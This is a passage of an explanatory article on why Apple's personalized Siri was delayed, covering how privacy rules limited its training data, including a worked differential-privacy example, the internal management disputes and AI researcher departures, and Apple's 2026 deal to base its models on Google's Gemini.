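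Engineers can turn such a record into a test to run on every new version, or use it to train the model to prefer the right email. With a million records, they can count how often the assistant picks an old trip and decide whether to fix that before other problems. They can also learn from users who don't complain. Someone who rephrases a request, or gives up and opens the mail app, probably did not get a good answer.

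Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) say in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the companies behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude store chat histories and use them to improve their models. They link this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. The technique does not require users' chats, though. Apple uses it too, but hires people to write prompts and compare the answers. It therefore gives up the reactions of users with a real need, such as getting to the airport.

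With Private Cloud Compute, Apple would learn a request's size, that it used Siri, and how long it took, but not whether Siri had found the right flight or last year's. Dittmar and colleagues independently tested Apple's model between December 2025 and early March 2026. They found, consistent with Apple's description, that the model stayed the same and that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. They also warned that the model might perform worse than Apple claimed because it does not learn from users. Their results on a standard test were somewhat below Apple's, but that doesn't show that missing user data was the reason.

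Apple's ordinary Siri transcripts fill only part of the gap, because they show what people ask for but not the private content needed to judge an answer. Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) gives the example of someone asking Siri to read their unread messages, which stay on the device because Apple's servers do not need them. Apple also files transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, which makes it hard to connect a failed request in the morning with a second attempt that evening. People had also learned over the years to ask Siri mostly for timers and music, so their requests were a poor guide to what they would ask a much better assistant.

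Apple's closest equivalent to a competitor's chat logs is the data from users who opt in to help improve Siri. Apple may store their requests and Siri's replies, and human graders may review some of them, along with relevant details such as contact names or installed apps. Apple's notice does not mention giving graders the emails or messages that Siri searched, though graders would often need these to tell whether Siri had found the right one.

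At WWDC in June 2026, Craig Federighi said of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). That matches Apple's description of Private Cloud Compute, but it is too broad for people who have joined the program that lets Apple store and review what they say to Siri.

### Paid annotators and invented mailboxes

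Apple paid people to produce some of the data it lacked. The 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes how Apple collected examples of tool calling. An annotator types a request into a test system with working tools and made-up databases. The model chooses its tool calls, and the annotator sees each call, its result and the final answer. If the model makes a wrong call, the annotator can return to that point, restore the databases to their earlier state, correct the call and let the model continue. Apple keeps the corrected path as an example for the model to imitate and the abandoned attempts as side branches.

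This data is better than a real user's log in one respect, because an annotator identifies the faulty step and fixes it, while a frustrated user may only say "wrong". Its weakness is that people wrote the databases, which Apple describes as "realistic". Someone who invents a mailbox to test flight questions will include a flight, but may not think to add years of airline advertising, a cancelled booking and a relative's itinerary forwarded by mistake. The annotators' requests are also somewhat artificial, because they don't need the answers.

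Apple also relied on *synthetic data*, examples written by a model. For mathematics, it had a model rephrase existing problems, make them harder or move them to new topics, then write several solutions to each. This suits mathematics because software can often check the solutions against a known answer. Apple made synthetic data for coding and tool calling too. For its summarising feature, larger models wrote summaries and Apple kept only the good ones to train the small model. But summaries are harder to judge than mathematical answers, and a model that invents emails will tend to repeat patterns it has already learned.

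Apple's rules did not stop it from asking people for real data. In a January 2026 disclosure about its datasets, Apple (2026) listed "data obtained through user studies" among its sources. Apple could therefore have paid volunteers to let it test Siri on their mail, but it has not said whether it did. Even volunteers' mail poses a problem, because it includes messages from people who never agreed to take part.

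### Polling devices without collecting mail

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to data so that a company can learn about a group while learning little about any one person. Apple had years of experience with it. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, an Apple paper from 2017, describes a system that reached hundreds of millions of users.

In a later research post, Apple explains how it adapted the method for Apple Intelligence. For Genmoji, its custom emoji feature, Apple queries randomly chosen devices to learn whether a certain fragment has appeared in a request. Each device returns the true answer some of the time and a random answer the rest of the time. Apple adjusts the amount of randomness so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

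This works for short phrases that many people type, but hardly anyone writes the same email as someone else. For email, Apple therefore uses a different procedure:

1. A language model writes a large set of invented messages on many topics. Apple's example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. Apple converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents features such as its language, topic and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
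3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the closest invented message.
4. The device sends back a noisy vote for that message. The real emails stay where they are.
5. Apple adds up the votes and uses the most popular messages to make training or test data. If the tennis message does well, Apple might include one about soccer in the next round.

The noise has a price, and *randomized response*, the simplest form of differential privacy, shows how large it can be. Suppose Apple wants to know what share of devices contain an email about a changed flight. Each device gives the true answer, yes or no, with probability

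p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, every answer is a coin flip. At ε = 1, a device tells the truth about 73.1 percent of the time. A device with such an email is then *e*, or about 2.7, times as likely to say yes as a device without one. Differential privacy guarantees that this ratio never exceeds e^ε, whatever the answer.

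Now suppose that Apple polls 100,000 devices, of which 5,000, or 5 percent, have such an email. About 3,655 of those send a yes, and because of the noise, so do about 25,549 of the other 95,000. Apple sees only the total, roughly 29,205. It would expect 26,894 if no device had such an email, and each percentage point of devices that do have one adds about 462. Dividing the surplus of 2,311 by 462 gives an estimate of 5 percent. A single yes reveals little about a device's owner, since it raises the chance that the owner has such an email only from 5 percent to about 12.5 percent.

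The total also varies by chance. With *n* devices and an expected share *q* of yes answers (here 0.292), the standard error of the estimate is

√(q(1 − q) / n) / (2p − 1)

The standard error is the typical size of the error. A result usually has to be about two standard errors above zero before anyone can be fairly confident it is real.

| Devices polled | Standard error when the true share is 5% | Share needed to stand out from zero |
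|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 percentage points | about 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.31 percentage points | about 0.6% |
| 10 million | 0.031 percentage points | about 0.06% |

With 1,000 devices, Apple could not reliably distinguish a 5 percent share from zero. With 100,000 it could estimate the share well, although without the noise about 5,000 would give the same precision. If a problem affected only one device in 2,000, Apple would have to poll about 15 million devices to put that share even two standard errors above zero.

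These are not Apple's settings. Its post does not give a value for ε, and its devices choose from many messages instead of answering one yes-or-no question. But with any method of this kind, common patterns survive the noise and rare ones disappear. Apple presents this as a benefit, because it guarantees that the company will not discover unique or rare requests. That makes sense for emoji, where Apple mainly wants to know what is popular. An assistant that works three times in four, however, already handles many of the popular cases, and its remaining failures may be mostly unusual ones.

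Adding more devices would not remove the email procedure's other limits. A device can vote only for messages Apple has invented, and if none resembles its owner's mail, it votes for the closest one. The votes can show that many people receive emails about flights, but not that an airline's change notice tends to arrive weeks after the booking and from a different address. Most importantly, the votes reflect only what is in the mailbox, so they can't show whether Siri answered correctly.

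Apple could extend the method to failures. For example, a device could detect that its owner had repeated a request within ten seconds and report this with added noise. This would help Apple count known kinds of failure, but not find new ones. The post does not describe such a use, and it lists Genmoji, Writing Tools, email summaries and several image features, but not Siri. The method also came too late to do much for the first version. When the post appeared, Apple was already polling devices about Genmoji, which it had released only in December 2024, but was still limiting the email procedure to beta software.

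### Did privacy cause the delay?

PhoneArena's *Apple employees reveal why its AI failed* reports that, according to people who work at Apple, the company's privacy rules drastically slowed its model training. The article contrasts Apple with OpenAI, which it says collects text from both the web and ChatGPT sessions. The employees are unnamed, and those who build models have a reason to blame a rule they did not make, but they would know what data they had requested and not received.

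HotHardware's *Apple Details Data Collection To Bolster AI*, summarising a Bloomberg report, attributes failures such as bad headline summaries to Apple training its models only on synthetic data. This is wrong as stated, because Apple's technical reports describe huge amounts of real web text, along with licensed material and examples written by people. The explanation is more believable if limited to private writing such as email, for which Apple had little except synthetic examples. Apple probably would not have built a polling system if it had been sure those examples resembled real private writing.

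Other complaints confuse training with memory. Before Siri AI came out, The Next Web's *Apple's Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* called privacy Apple's "competitive differentiator, and also its excuse". It argued that a Siri which forgets a user's preferences after 30 days cannot learn from their history as ChatGPT can. But an assistant that looks up a user's old chats is using them as personal context, which doesn't require training a model on anyone's data. According to a Bloomberg newsletter quoted by MacRumors (2026), users could also choose to keep their conversations for 30 days, a year or forever. The 30-day limit also couldn't have affected a product that had failed its tests more than a year earlier.

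The main objection to the privacy explanation is that Apple's rivals also built their models mostly from public, licensed and synthetic text. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) describes companies turning to private data because they had already used what was publicly available. The paper, written in March 2025, the month Apple announced the delay, notes that encrypted messages on the major platforms were still off limits for training. So Apple's competitors had not gained an advantage by training on users' private chats.

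Meta trained Llama 4 partly on people's conversations with its AI assistant, which Apple's rule would forbid. Graders in Apple's 2025 tests still preferred Apple's server model to Llama 4 Scout, although Scout scored higher on standard benchmarks. Apple could therefore compete with such a model without training on user data, but the two models differed in many other ways, so the result does not show that user data is useless.

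User data probably helps more in the later stages, when developers teach a model to handle real requests. OpenAI and Google had an advantage here in general conversation. The more basic problem for the personalized Siri was that Apple had never released it, so Apple would have had no logs of public use under any privacy policy. Apple could test the software on employees' phones, and Federighi reportedly found that keynote features were failing when he used it on his own.

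Bloomberg, as quoted by Tsai, mainly blamed the split between Siri's old and new code, which better training data would not have fixed. Better data might still have helped the new code choose the right email more often.

Apple kept the rule about users' data for the models behind Siri AI, which it released in September 2026. This is good evidence that the rule did not make such an assistant impossible. It is weaker evidence that the rule did not make Apple's models worse, because Apple built them with Google, whose own models may have benefited from its users' chats.

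The lack of user data therefore seems to have been a real handicap, but a poor explanation for the delay. It made failures harder to find and slower to fix, and the handicap would have grown after release, when competitors could learn from every bad answer their products gave. Apple's preference for on-device processing probably harmed the first version more, because it forced Siri to use a small model for much of its work. That was also a privacy decision, but it concerned where the software runs, and more training data would have only partly made up for the small model's limits.

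### What users get in return

In November 2024, before Apple announced the delay, Lovejoy (2024) argued in *LLM Siri* that the wait for a better Siri was frustrating but that the "privacy payoff" would be worth it. The privacy benefit is clearest for messages. Knodel and colleagues conclude that training a shared model on messages from a service like iMessage is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, which is supposed to prevent outsiders from learning anything about the content. Even a noisy vote about someone's iMessages would fail that strict definition, because it would reveal a little. Apple's post describes sampling emails, which usually lack this protection.

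Consent only partly solves the problem. If a user agrees to share a conversation about a parent's medical appointment, the parent has not agreed. Stored data also creates risks unrelated to training, since hackers can steal it and governments can demand it. Apple avoids both risks once it deletes a request.

Users can only benefit if Apple does what it promises. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing it lets others test Apple's claims. Dittmar and colleagues tested the claims about Private Cloud Compute and confirmed that Apple's devices follow its published protocol in most respects. They also found that Apple's servers accepted some supposedly single-use access tokens several times, and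 that extra data stored with the tokens could allow someone with access to all the relevant parts to work out which requests came from the same device.

Apple's protection also ends when a user chooses to send a question to ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI may log the requests of people who sign in to a ChatGPT account and may use them to train its models. A signed-in user's question to Siri can therefore help train ChatGPT, even though Apple's own rule prevents it from using that question to train its foundation models.

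## Who ran the project and who left

Apple's managers chose the two-part design, the chip budget and the rules on user data. Before March 2025, two senior vice presidents shared responsibility for the work the personalized Siri depended on. John Giannandrea ran the artificial intelligence and machine learning group, which developed Siri and Apple's language models. Craig Federighi ran software engineering, which developed iOS and Apple's other operating systems.

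### Two groups, one assistant

Federighi had once run Siri. In 2018 Apple hired Giannandrea, who had led search and AI at Google, and Federighi handed Siri over to him. "This is exactly the kind of person we needed for AI", Federighi told his staff, according to a May 2025 Bloomberg investigation that MacDailyNews (2025) reprints at length.

Siri had already passed through several departments, and employees called it a "hot potato". AppleInsider's *Behind the scenes, Siri's failed iOS 18 upgrade* summarises an April 2025 article in The Information about the years of friction behind the delay. Before 2018, Siri's engineers felt like second-class citizens because the software group controlled iOS updates and did not prioritise Siri fixes. The software engineers thought the Siri team could not keep up with them. After Siri moved to Giannandrea, the software group still controlled the updates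 that carried the Siri team's work.

Giannandrea's group could fix the language model and Siri's own code, but a change to the operating system had to compete with everything else Federighi's group had planned for the next release. If the personalized Siri kept finding last year's flight, for example, the fault might lie in the model, in Siri's code or in the way the operating system indexes mail. Only Tim Cook had authority over both groups if they disagreed, and he usually left product decisions to others.

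Federighi's group also built its own AI team, Intelligent Systems, with hundreds of machine learning engineers. Some of them made demos of controlling apps by voice without Siri, which annoyed the Siri team. According to Tom's Guide's *New Siri report reveals epic dysfunction within Apple*, the software group was responsible for most of what Apple released as Apple Intelligence. John Gruber, quoted in *How Apple Fumbled Siri’s AI Makeover* (2025), wrote that having hundreds of such engineers outside the AI division "sounds like the definition of dysfunction".

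In 2023 Apple's managers told engineers not to put other companies' models into Apple products. The software group then had to rely on its rival, the AI group, to build the models for any new feature. Employees told The Information that the AI group's models did not perform as well as OpenAI's. When Apple chose an outside chatbot for Siri in 2024, Giannandrea reportedly preferred Google's Gemini to ChatGPT on privacy grounds, but lost to Apple's corporate development team, as Tsai notes.

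### What employees blamed

More than half a dozen former members of the AI group told The Information that poor leadership caused the group's problems, according to 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*. They singled out Robby Walker, who ran Siri under Giannandrea, as lacking ambition and avoiding risk.

They said Walker celebrated small gains, such as faster responses, and spent more than two years working to let people say "Siri" instead of "Hey Siri". In 2023 one team wanted to use language models to help Siri notice when a user was in distress. Walker said no because he wanted to focus on the next release, but the team went ahead without telling him, with help from the software group.

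The former employees also criticised Giannandrea. He had declined requests to replace Siri's managers, and he believed that improving the training data and the collection of answers from the web would fix the assistant. After ChatGPT came out, he told staff he did not think chatbots added much for users. Engineers said the AI group reacted to ChatGPT with little urgency, while people in the software group were soon showing Federighi what they could do with the technology.

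Some of the hostility had more ordinary causes. Software engineers resented the AI group's higher pay, faster promotions and longer holidays, and they turned its initials, AI/ML, into "AIMLess". One executive said of the group, "They just don't execute". Siegler, in *There's No Free Lunch at Apple*, quotes Bloomberg's investigation, which found that some of Giannandrea's engineers got meal vouchers while they rushed to finish Apple Intelligence. Apple's staff normally pay for their lunch.

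Bloomberg's sources were more critical of Federighi than The Information's were. Several colleagues said he had long been reluctant to invest heavily in AI because he did not consider it essential to phones and computers and did not want to take people away from the yearly system updates. A longtime executive said Federighi was not someone to propose projects needing "big budgets and a ton more people". This is compatible with his interest in the 2023 demonstrations, since a manager can want new features without wanting to fund a large research effort.

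All these sources are unnamed. The former AI staff are more believable than most because they were criticising their own bosses rather than a rival department, although people who have quit often have grievances. The complaints also predate the failure they seem to explain. In 2023 The Information interviewed more than three dozen former employees, and MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* (2023) quotes its finding that "petty turf battles" had already made a mess of the Siri team by 2018. Siri's leaders had also been unwilling to invest in tools for analysing how people used it, so Apple's privacy rules were only one reason its engineers knew so little about Siri's failures.

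Giannandrea reportedly told colleagues that much of the blame belonged to marketing, for promoting unfinished features. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but another of The Information's sources, a former employee, partly supports him. The former employee said the WWDC demonstration of the flight question surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen those features working. On their test devices, the only new feature from the demonstration was the coloured ribbon around the edge of the screen. The Information added that Apple had previously shown a feature only if it already ran on test devices and the marketing team had checked that it could ship on time.

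Federighi later said that Apple had filmed real working software. Both accounts could be true if a small group built the prototype and kept it secret, which would not be unusual at Apple. In that case, many of the people who had to finish the features would have had no chance to say whether a year was enough. MacRumors called the demonstration "effectively fictitious", which goes further than the former employee, who described only what the Siri team had seen.

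Bad relations between the groups cannot fully explain the delay, because Apple still released most of the other Apple Intelligence features. But the personalized Siri was the feature that poor cooperation was most likely to damage, because it needed the AI group's assistant and models to work closely with the software group's apps and operating system.

### How Rockwell got Siri

In early 2025, senior executives met to discuss Apple Intelligence, which had been poorly received, and the Siri overhaul, which was about to be delayed. 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup* quotes Bloomberg's June 2026 account of the meeting. Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, opened the meeting, and Federighi did most of the talking. Giannandrea also attended. The group had to agree on a recommendation to Cook, who was not there.

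Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, volunteered to fix Siri, which he had wanted to do for years. Soon after joining Apple in 2015, he proposed turning Siri into an always-on companion, but mainly succeeded in getting it better voices. He had also experienced the problem directly on the headset project, where the effort to add voice control was slow and hostile, according to The Information.

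According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Knew Its AI Was Failing* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's report, Rockwell wanted to replace Giannandrea altogether and report to Cook. Federighi insisted that Siri and AI belong to software engineering, with Rockwell under him, and won. Apple told its staff about the change on 20 March 2025, as Fortune reported, 13 days after it had confirmed the delay. Gruber wrote that day, in Daring Fireball's *Gurman* (2025), that this was "a turf battle that Craig Federighi just won". Details Bloomberg published 15 months later support that reading.

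Rockwell replaced much of Siri's management with his deputies from the Vision Pro. Walker lost most of his engineers and moved to another project. Federighi relaxed the ban on outside models and let Siri's engineers use open-source ones. In April, Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* that Apple would also move a robotics team from Giannandrea to John Ternus, the head of hardware. By then, Giannandrea had lost hundreds of engineers in four months.

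Giannandrea kept the research teams and the foundation models when Siri moved to Rockwell. The move put Siri and iOS under the same executive for the first time since 2018, but it separated Siri from the people who built its models. If Rockwell wanted to change a model, he now had to ask a group that reported to someone else.

Bloomberg gave two reasons why Apple did not remove Giannandrea completely. In March it reported that an abrupt exit would have signalled turmoil. Gruber didn't believe this, because postponing the main Siri features had already signalled turmoil. By May, Bloomberg was reporting that Federighi and others feared that the researchers Giannandrea had recruited would follow him. That is a better reason, and Apple did soon begin to lose researchers, though the first left while Giannandrea was still in charge of the models.

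### Giannandrea's retirement

Apple ended the arrangement on 1 December 2025, when it announced that Giannandrea was stepping down. It put Amar Subramanya in charge of foundation models, machine learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, and Eddy Cue, the head of services.

| Area | Before March 2025 | March to November 2025 | From December 2025 |
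|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Giannandrea | Federighi | Federighi |
| Foundation models | Giannandrea | Giannandrea | Federighi, through Subramanya |
| iOS | Federighi | Federighi | Federighi |
| Search and AI infrastructure | Giannandrea | Giannandrea | Khan and Cue |

Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he became head of engineering for its Gemini assistant, and had then worked briefly at Microsoft. At Apple he took over only part of Giannandrea's organisation, as a vice president reporting to Federighi, whereas Giannandrea had been a senior vice president reporting to Cook. Smith (2025), in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran*, therefore overstated his role by presenting him as Giannandrea's successor in charge of Apple's AI strategy.

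In the announcement, Apple did not mention the delay or suggest that anyone had forced Giannandrea out. Cook thanked him for building the company's AI work but credited Federighi with overseeing the personalized Siri. That statement publicly supports the most important part of Bloomberg's March account, that Siri had moved to Federighi, but the claim that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea still relies on unnamed sources.

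Ternus succeeded Cook as chief executive in September 2026, the month Apple released Siri AI. Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, reported that by November Ternus was pressing Federighi for a more ambitious AI plan. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, a Swiss summary of a Bloomberg newsletter, reported that Rockwell might give up Siri or leave Apple during 2027, and that his duties would probably go to Subramanya and Sebastien Marineau, one of Federighi's deputies. Siegler described Marineau as Walker's main rival in the years before the shake-up.

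Apple also laid off some Siri staff that month. The cuts reportedly affected people who maintained the older infrastructure, not those who worked on the new AI systems, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*.

### The departures

Most of the researchers who left Apple in 2025 and early 2026 came from the foundation models team. Ruoming Pang led this team of roughly 100 people, according to *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025). The table lists the main departures and Walker's move inside Apple. Most of the dates are when the news was reported, which may be a few weeks after the decisions.

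| Date | Person | Role at Apple | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Robby Walker | Senior director in charge of Siri | Another project at Apple |
| June 2025 | Tom Gunter | Senior model researcher and deputy to Pang | Left after eight years |
| July 2025 | Ruoming Pang | Head of the foundation models team | Meta |
| July 2025 | Bowen Zhang | Foundation models team | Meta |
| By August 2025 | Brandon McKinzie, Dian Ang Yap | AI staff | OpenAI |
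| October 2025 | Ke Yang | Newly appointed head of an AI web search project | Meta |
| December 2025 | John Giannandrea | Head of AI | Adviser until retirement in spring 2026 |
| January 2026 | Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang | Foundation models team | Meta |
| January 2026 | Zirui Wang | Foundation models team | Google DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Yinfei Yang | Foundation models team | Founded a company |
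| January 2026 | Stuart Bowers | Vice president who helped lead Siri's modernisation | Google DeepMind |

Except for Giannandrea's retirement, the information about these moves comes from press reports. Bloomberg first reported most of them, including the January departures, which it covered in *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026). iClarified's *Apple Loses Top Siri Executive and More AI Researchers* (2026) describes Bowers's part in the Siri work. The two moves to OpenAI appear in iphonewalle's *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri, But the Talent It's Losing* (2025), a copy of a MacRumors item about a Financial Times article. The newspaper counted around a dozen AI staff who left for rivals between January and early August 2025.

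The table names seven people who left the foundation models team over eight months. They made up about 7 percent of the team, which is not unusual turnover for a technology company, but several were among its leaders. Gunter and Zirui Wang are the first two names on Apple's 2024 report about its models. Most of the engineers had reported directly to Pang, so his successor, Zhifeng Chen, had to add a layer of managers. Gurman named four people who might fill those jobs, and one of them, Zirui Wang, had joined Google DeepMind within seven months.

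Larger departure numbers in the press refer to other kinds of staff. For example, OpenAI hired more than two dozen people from Apple in 2025, but they had worked on hardware, including wearables, cameras and audio.

In mid-2025, engineers behind MLX, Apple's open-source software for running machine learning on its chips, threatened to quit as a group, which AppleInsider called "a near-mutiny". Apple made counteroffers to keep them.

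### What Meta offered

Gurman first reported that Meta had offered Pang tens of millions of dollars a year. Three days later, Shibu (2025), in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, cited a newer Bloomberg figure of more than $200 million over several years, mostly in stock. The two reports are consistent, since $200 million over four years would be $50 million a year. For comparison, Fortune (2025) reported that the top base salary for a Meta research engineer was $440,000, though stock and bonuses could double or triple the total.

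Meta confirmed that it had hired Pang but not what it paid him. Its spokesman Andy Stone complained that people had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. He was responding to a separate report of offers of up to $300 million, but his complaint is still a reason to treat the figure for Pang as approximate.

According to iClarified's *Meta Poaches Apple AI Exec With $200M Pay Package [Report]* (2025), Apple did not try to match the offer, which was far above its normal pay for any executive except Cook. It could easily have afforded to, since the whole package cost less than an average day of its share buybacks in 2024. But matching it would have upset the pay structure for everyone else, with no guarantee that Pang's team could catch up with the best models.

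In January 2026, The Information reported that Federighi also worried about the pay leading AI engineers would demand, and thought they would want more than he earned himself. AppleInsider, summarising the article, adds that he was known to question how much his teams spent on snacks.

### What the dates rule out

Gunter was the first researcher in the table to leave, in June 2025. Apple had confirmed the delay three months earlier, so none of these researchers' departures can have caused it.

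Some people left earlier. The Financial Times began its count of departures in January 2025, and The Information reported that repeated changes of plan had driven some of Siri's staff to quit, which helped put the release at risk. Their departures may have slowed the first version, but according to that report they left because the project was already in trouble, so they could not have started the delay.

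The departures could have affected the rebuilt version of Siri. Bowers, who had helped lead that work, left a few weeks before Bloomberg reported new problems in testing in February 2026. The team had been writing the software for months, so his departure was too recent to have caused the problems, but it could have made them slower to fix.

The researchers' reasons for leaving are less clear. In early July 2025 Gurman reported that Siri's new leaders were considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that these discussions had hurt morale on the foundation models team "in recent weeks". That is understandable, because someone who spends two years training a model wants people to use it, and these researchers had learned that Apple might choose a competitor's model for the most important use. Several engineers had told colleagues that they also planned to leave, for Meta or elsewhere.

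But Meta was also hiring from companies that had no such doubts about their own models. On the day Pang's move became public, Meta hired one researcher from OpenAI and another who had worked on Claude at Anthropic. Pang's offer was large enough to explain his decision even without low morale. The talks with suppliers more convincingly explain the departures of people who received ordinary offers or who, like Yinfei Yang, left to start something of their own.

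The January 2026 departures came around the time the Google deal was announced. PYMNTS's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers to Meta and Google* repeats Bloomberg's report that the decision to outsource some of the technology to Google was unpopular with staff. But changing jobs usually takes weeks or months, so some of these researchers had probably decided to leave before the announcement. They would have known about the talks, and Giannandrea's removal in December may also have influenced them.

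The departures can explain at most part of Apple's decision to use Google's models, because Apple was already considering outside models when Pang left. It was also still developing a version of Siri based on his team's models, and losing him and several senior colleagues made that option riskier. But before he left, Apple's best server model had already trailed GPT-4o in the company's own tests. Federighi reportedly believed that Apple's models could not compete with Google's, and he could have reached that conclusion even if everyone had stayed.

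## The search for an outside model and the deal with Google

Since December 2024 Siri had been able to pass questions to ChatGPT, but Apple's own software still ran the assistant. In 2025 Apple began looking for another company's model to run it. Apple and Google announced their deal in a four-sentence statement, and most of what outsiders know about the search comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

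### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (30 June 2025) reported that Apple had talked with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and had asked both to train versions of their models that Apple could test on its own cloud infrastructure. Under such an arrangement, Apple would run the supplier's model itself, so users' requests would not go to the supplier, whereas requests to ChatGPT go to OpenAI.

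In August, Apple was still building two versions of the new Siri, according to Engadget's *Apple is reportedly considering using Gemini to power the new Siri*. Linwood used Apple's own models, and Glenwood used outside technology. 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp*, summarising Bloomberg's June report, says that Anthropic's technology had already done better than Apple's in several rounds of testing.

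Anthropic was the leading candidate for some time, but it wanted a steeply rising fee of several billion dollars a year. According to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Reece (2025), these terms led Apple to bring in other companies. On 22 August, Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple had recently approached Google, and that Google had started training a model that could run on Apple's servers. By 5 November, the two companies were finalising an agreement.

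According to MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026), Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter behind most of these stories, said in a January 2026 podcast interview that Apple had been going to "rebuild Siri around Claude", but that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel" with a price that doubled every year for three years. A CNET article reposted in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* gives a much lower price for Anthropic, $1.5 billion a year, which it also attributes to Bloomberg.

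The reported prices for Anthropic differ widely. If "several billion" means three, and the price doubled after the first year and again after the second, Apple would have paid $21 billion over three years. At a steady $1.5 billion a year, it would have paid $4.5 billion. Google's reported price of about $1 billion a year comes to $3 billion, so Anthropic would have cost seven times as much in the first case and 1.5 times as much in the second. None of these accounts includes Anthropic's view of the negotiations. Gurman added that Apple used custom versions of Claude on its own servers for internal work, so the quality of Anthropic's models does not seem to have been the problem.

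OpenAI's role is the least clear. In January 2026 a person close to the company told the Financial Times that OpenAI had made "a conscious decision" the previous autumn not to supply Apple with a custom model, and would concentrate on its own AI device. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* points out that this doesn't establish whether Apple ever offered a contract. Google had been training a model for Apple since August, so by autumn OpenAI may have had little chance of getting the job.

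Still, OpenAI had good reasons to be unenthusiastic. According to a source cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026), the existing ChatGPT arrangement had brought OpenAI almost no extra traffic, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had hoped for billions in revenue. OpenAI was also planning a device to compete with the iPhone, so it had little interest in improving Apple's.

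Google makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor, so it had a similar reason to refuse. But it already had a very profitable search deal with Apple, and in a passage quoted by Gruber (2025), Gurman cited that relationship as one reason Google "made more sense financially". Gruber wondered why Google would accept so little and guessed, plausibly, that it might value keeping OpenAI and Anthropic out of Apple's products. Anthropic had no search business to protect and needed to make its money from the model itself.

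### The joint statement of 12 January 2026

In November 2025, Bloomberg expected, almost correctly, that Apple would treat Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier and say little in public. On 12 January 2026, Google published a joint statement of fewer than a hundred words (Google, 2026), and Apple gave CNBC a comment in almost the same words. According to Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google*, that was the whole announcement.

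The companies described a "multi-year collaboration" without giving an end date. Apple's next foundation models would be "based on" Google's "Gemini models and cloud technology". "Based on" could mean that Apple would run a Gemini model with some extra training of its own, use Gemini's answers to train smaller models (distillation), or do both. "Cloud technology" could mean that Apple would keep renting Google's chips for training, as it had for earlier models, or that Google's data centres would handle Siri requests.

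According to the statement, the new models would "help power" future Apple Intelligence features, including "a more personalized Siri coming this year". The word "help" allowed Apple to keep using its own models too. The promise to release the new Siri that year was the firmest commitment in the statement, and Apple met it that September.

The companies' only stated reason for the deal was that Apple had determined, after "careful evaluation", that Google's technology provided "the most capable foundation" for its models. This is hard to reconcile with Gurman's report, as Gruber relates it, that Anthropic had come out ahead of Google in Apple's internal comparison. One possible explanation is that Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, after most of the testing. Another is that "foundation" also referred to things besides a model's answers, such as Google's computing capacity or its willingness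 to build a custom version. Or Apple may have preferred not to announce that it had picked the cheaper option.

The companies also promised that Apple Intelligence would "continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute". Private Cloud Compute is defined by its software and security rules, and the companies did not specify whose data centres would house it, though most readers assumed that Apple would own the servers. In February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google was Apple's "preferred cloud provider", and 9to5Mac's *Google execs suggest Gemini-powered Siri will, in fact, run on Google’s own* concluded that Siri would probably run on Google's servers. Pichai's words did not establish this, because a cloud provider may supply only the computers for training. The conclusion proved partly right in June, when Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to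 Google's data centres.

The statement contains no price and no description of the Gemini model. Nor did the companies mention:

- whether Apple could use other suppliers for the same job (Fortune's Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, describe the deal as not exclusive);
- whether Google would receive any user data or share in any revenue;
- what Apple could keep using if the collaboration ended.

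Apple's independence depends heavily on whether it is allowed to keep the models it derives from Gemini. If it is, it could end the deal with a working assistant and improve it alone; otherwise, it would need a replacement ready on the day the contract ends.

### What the sources add

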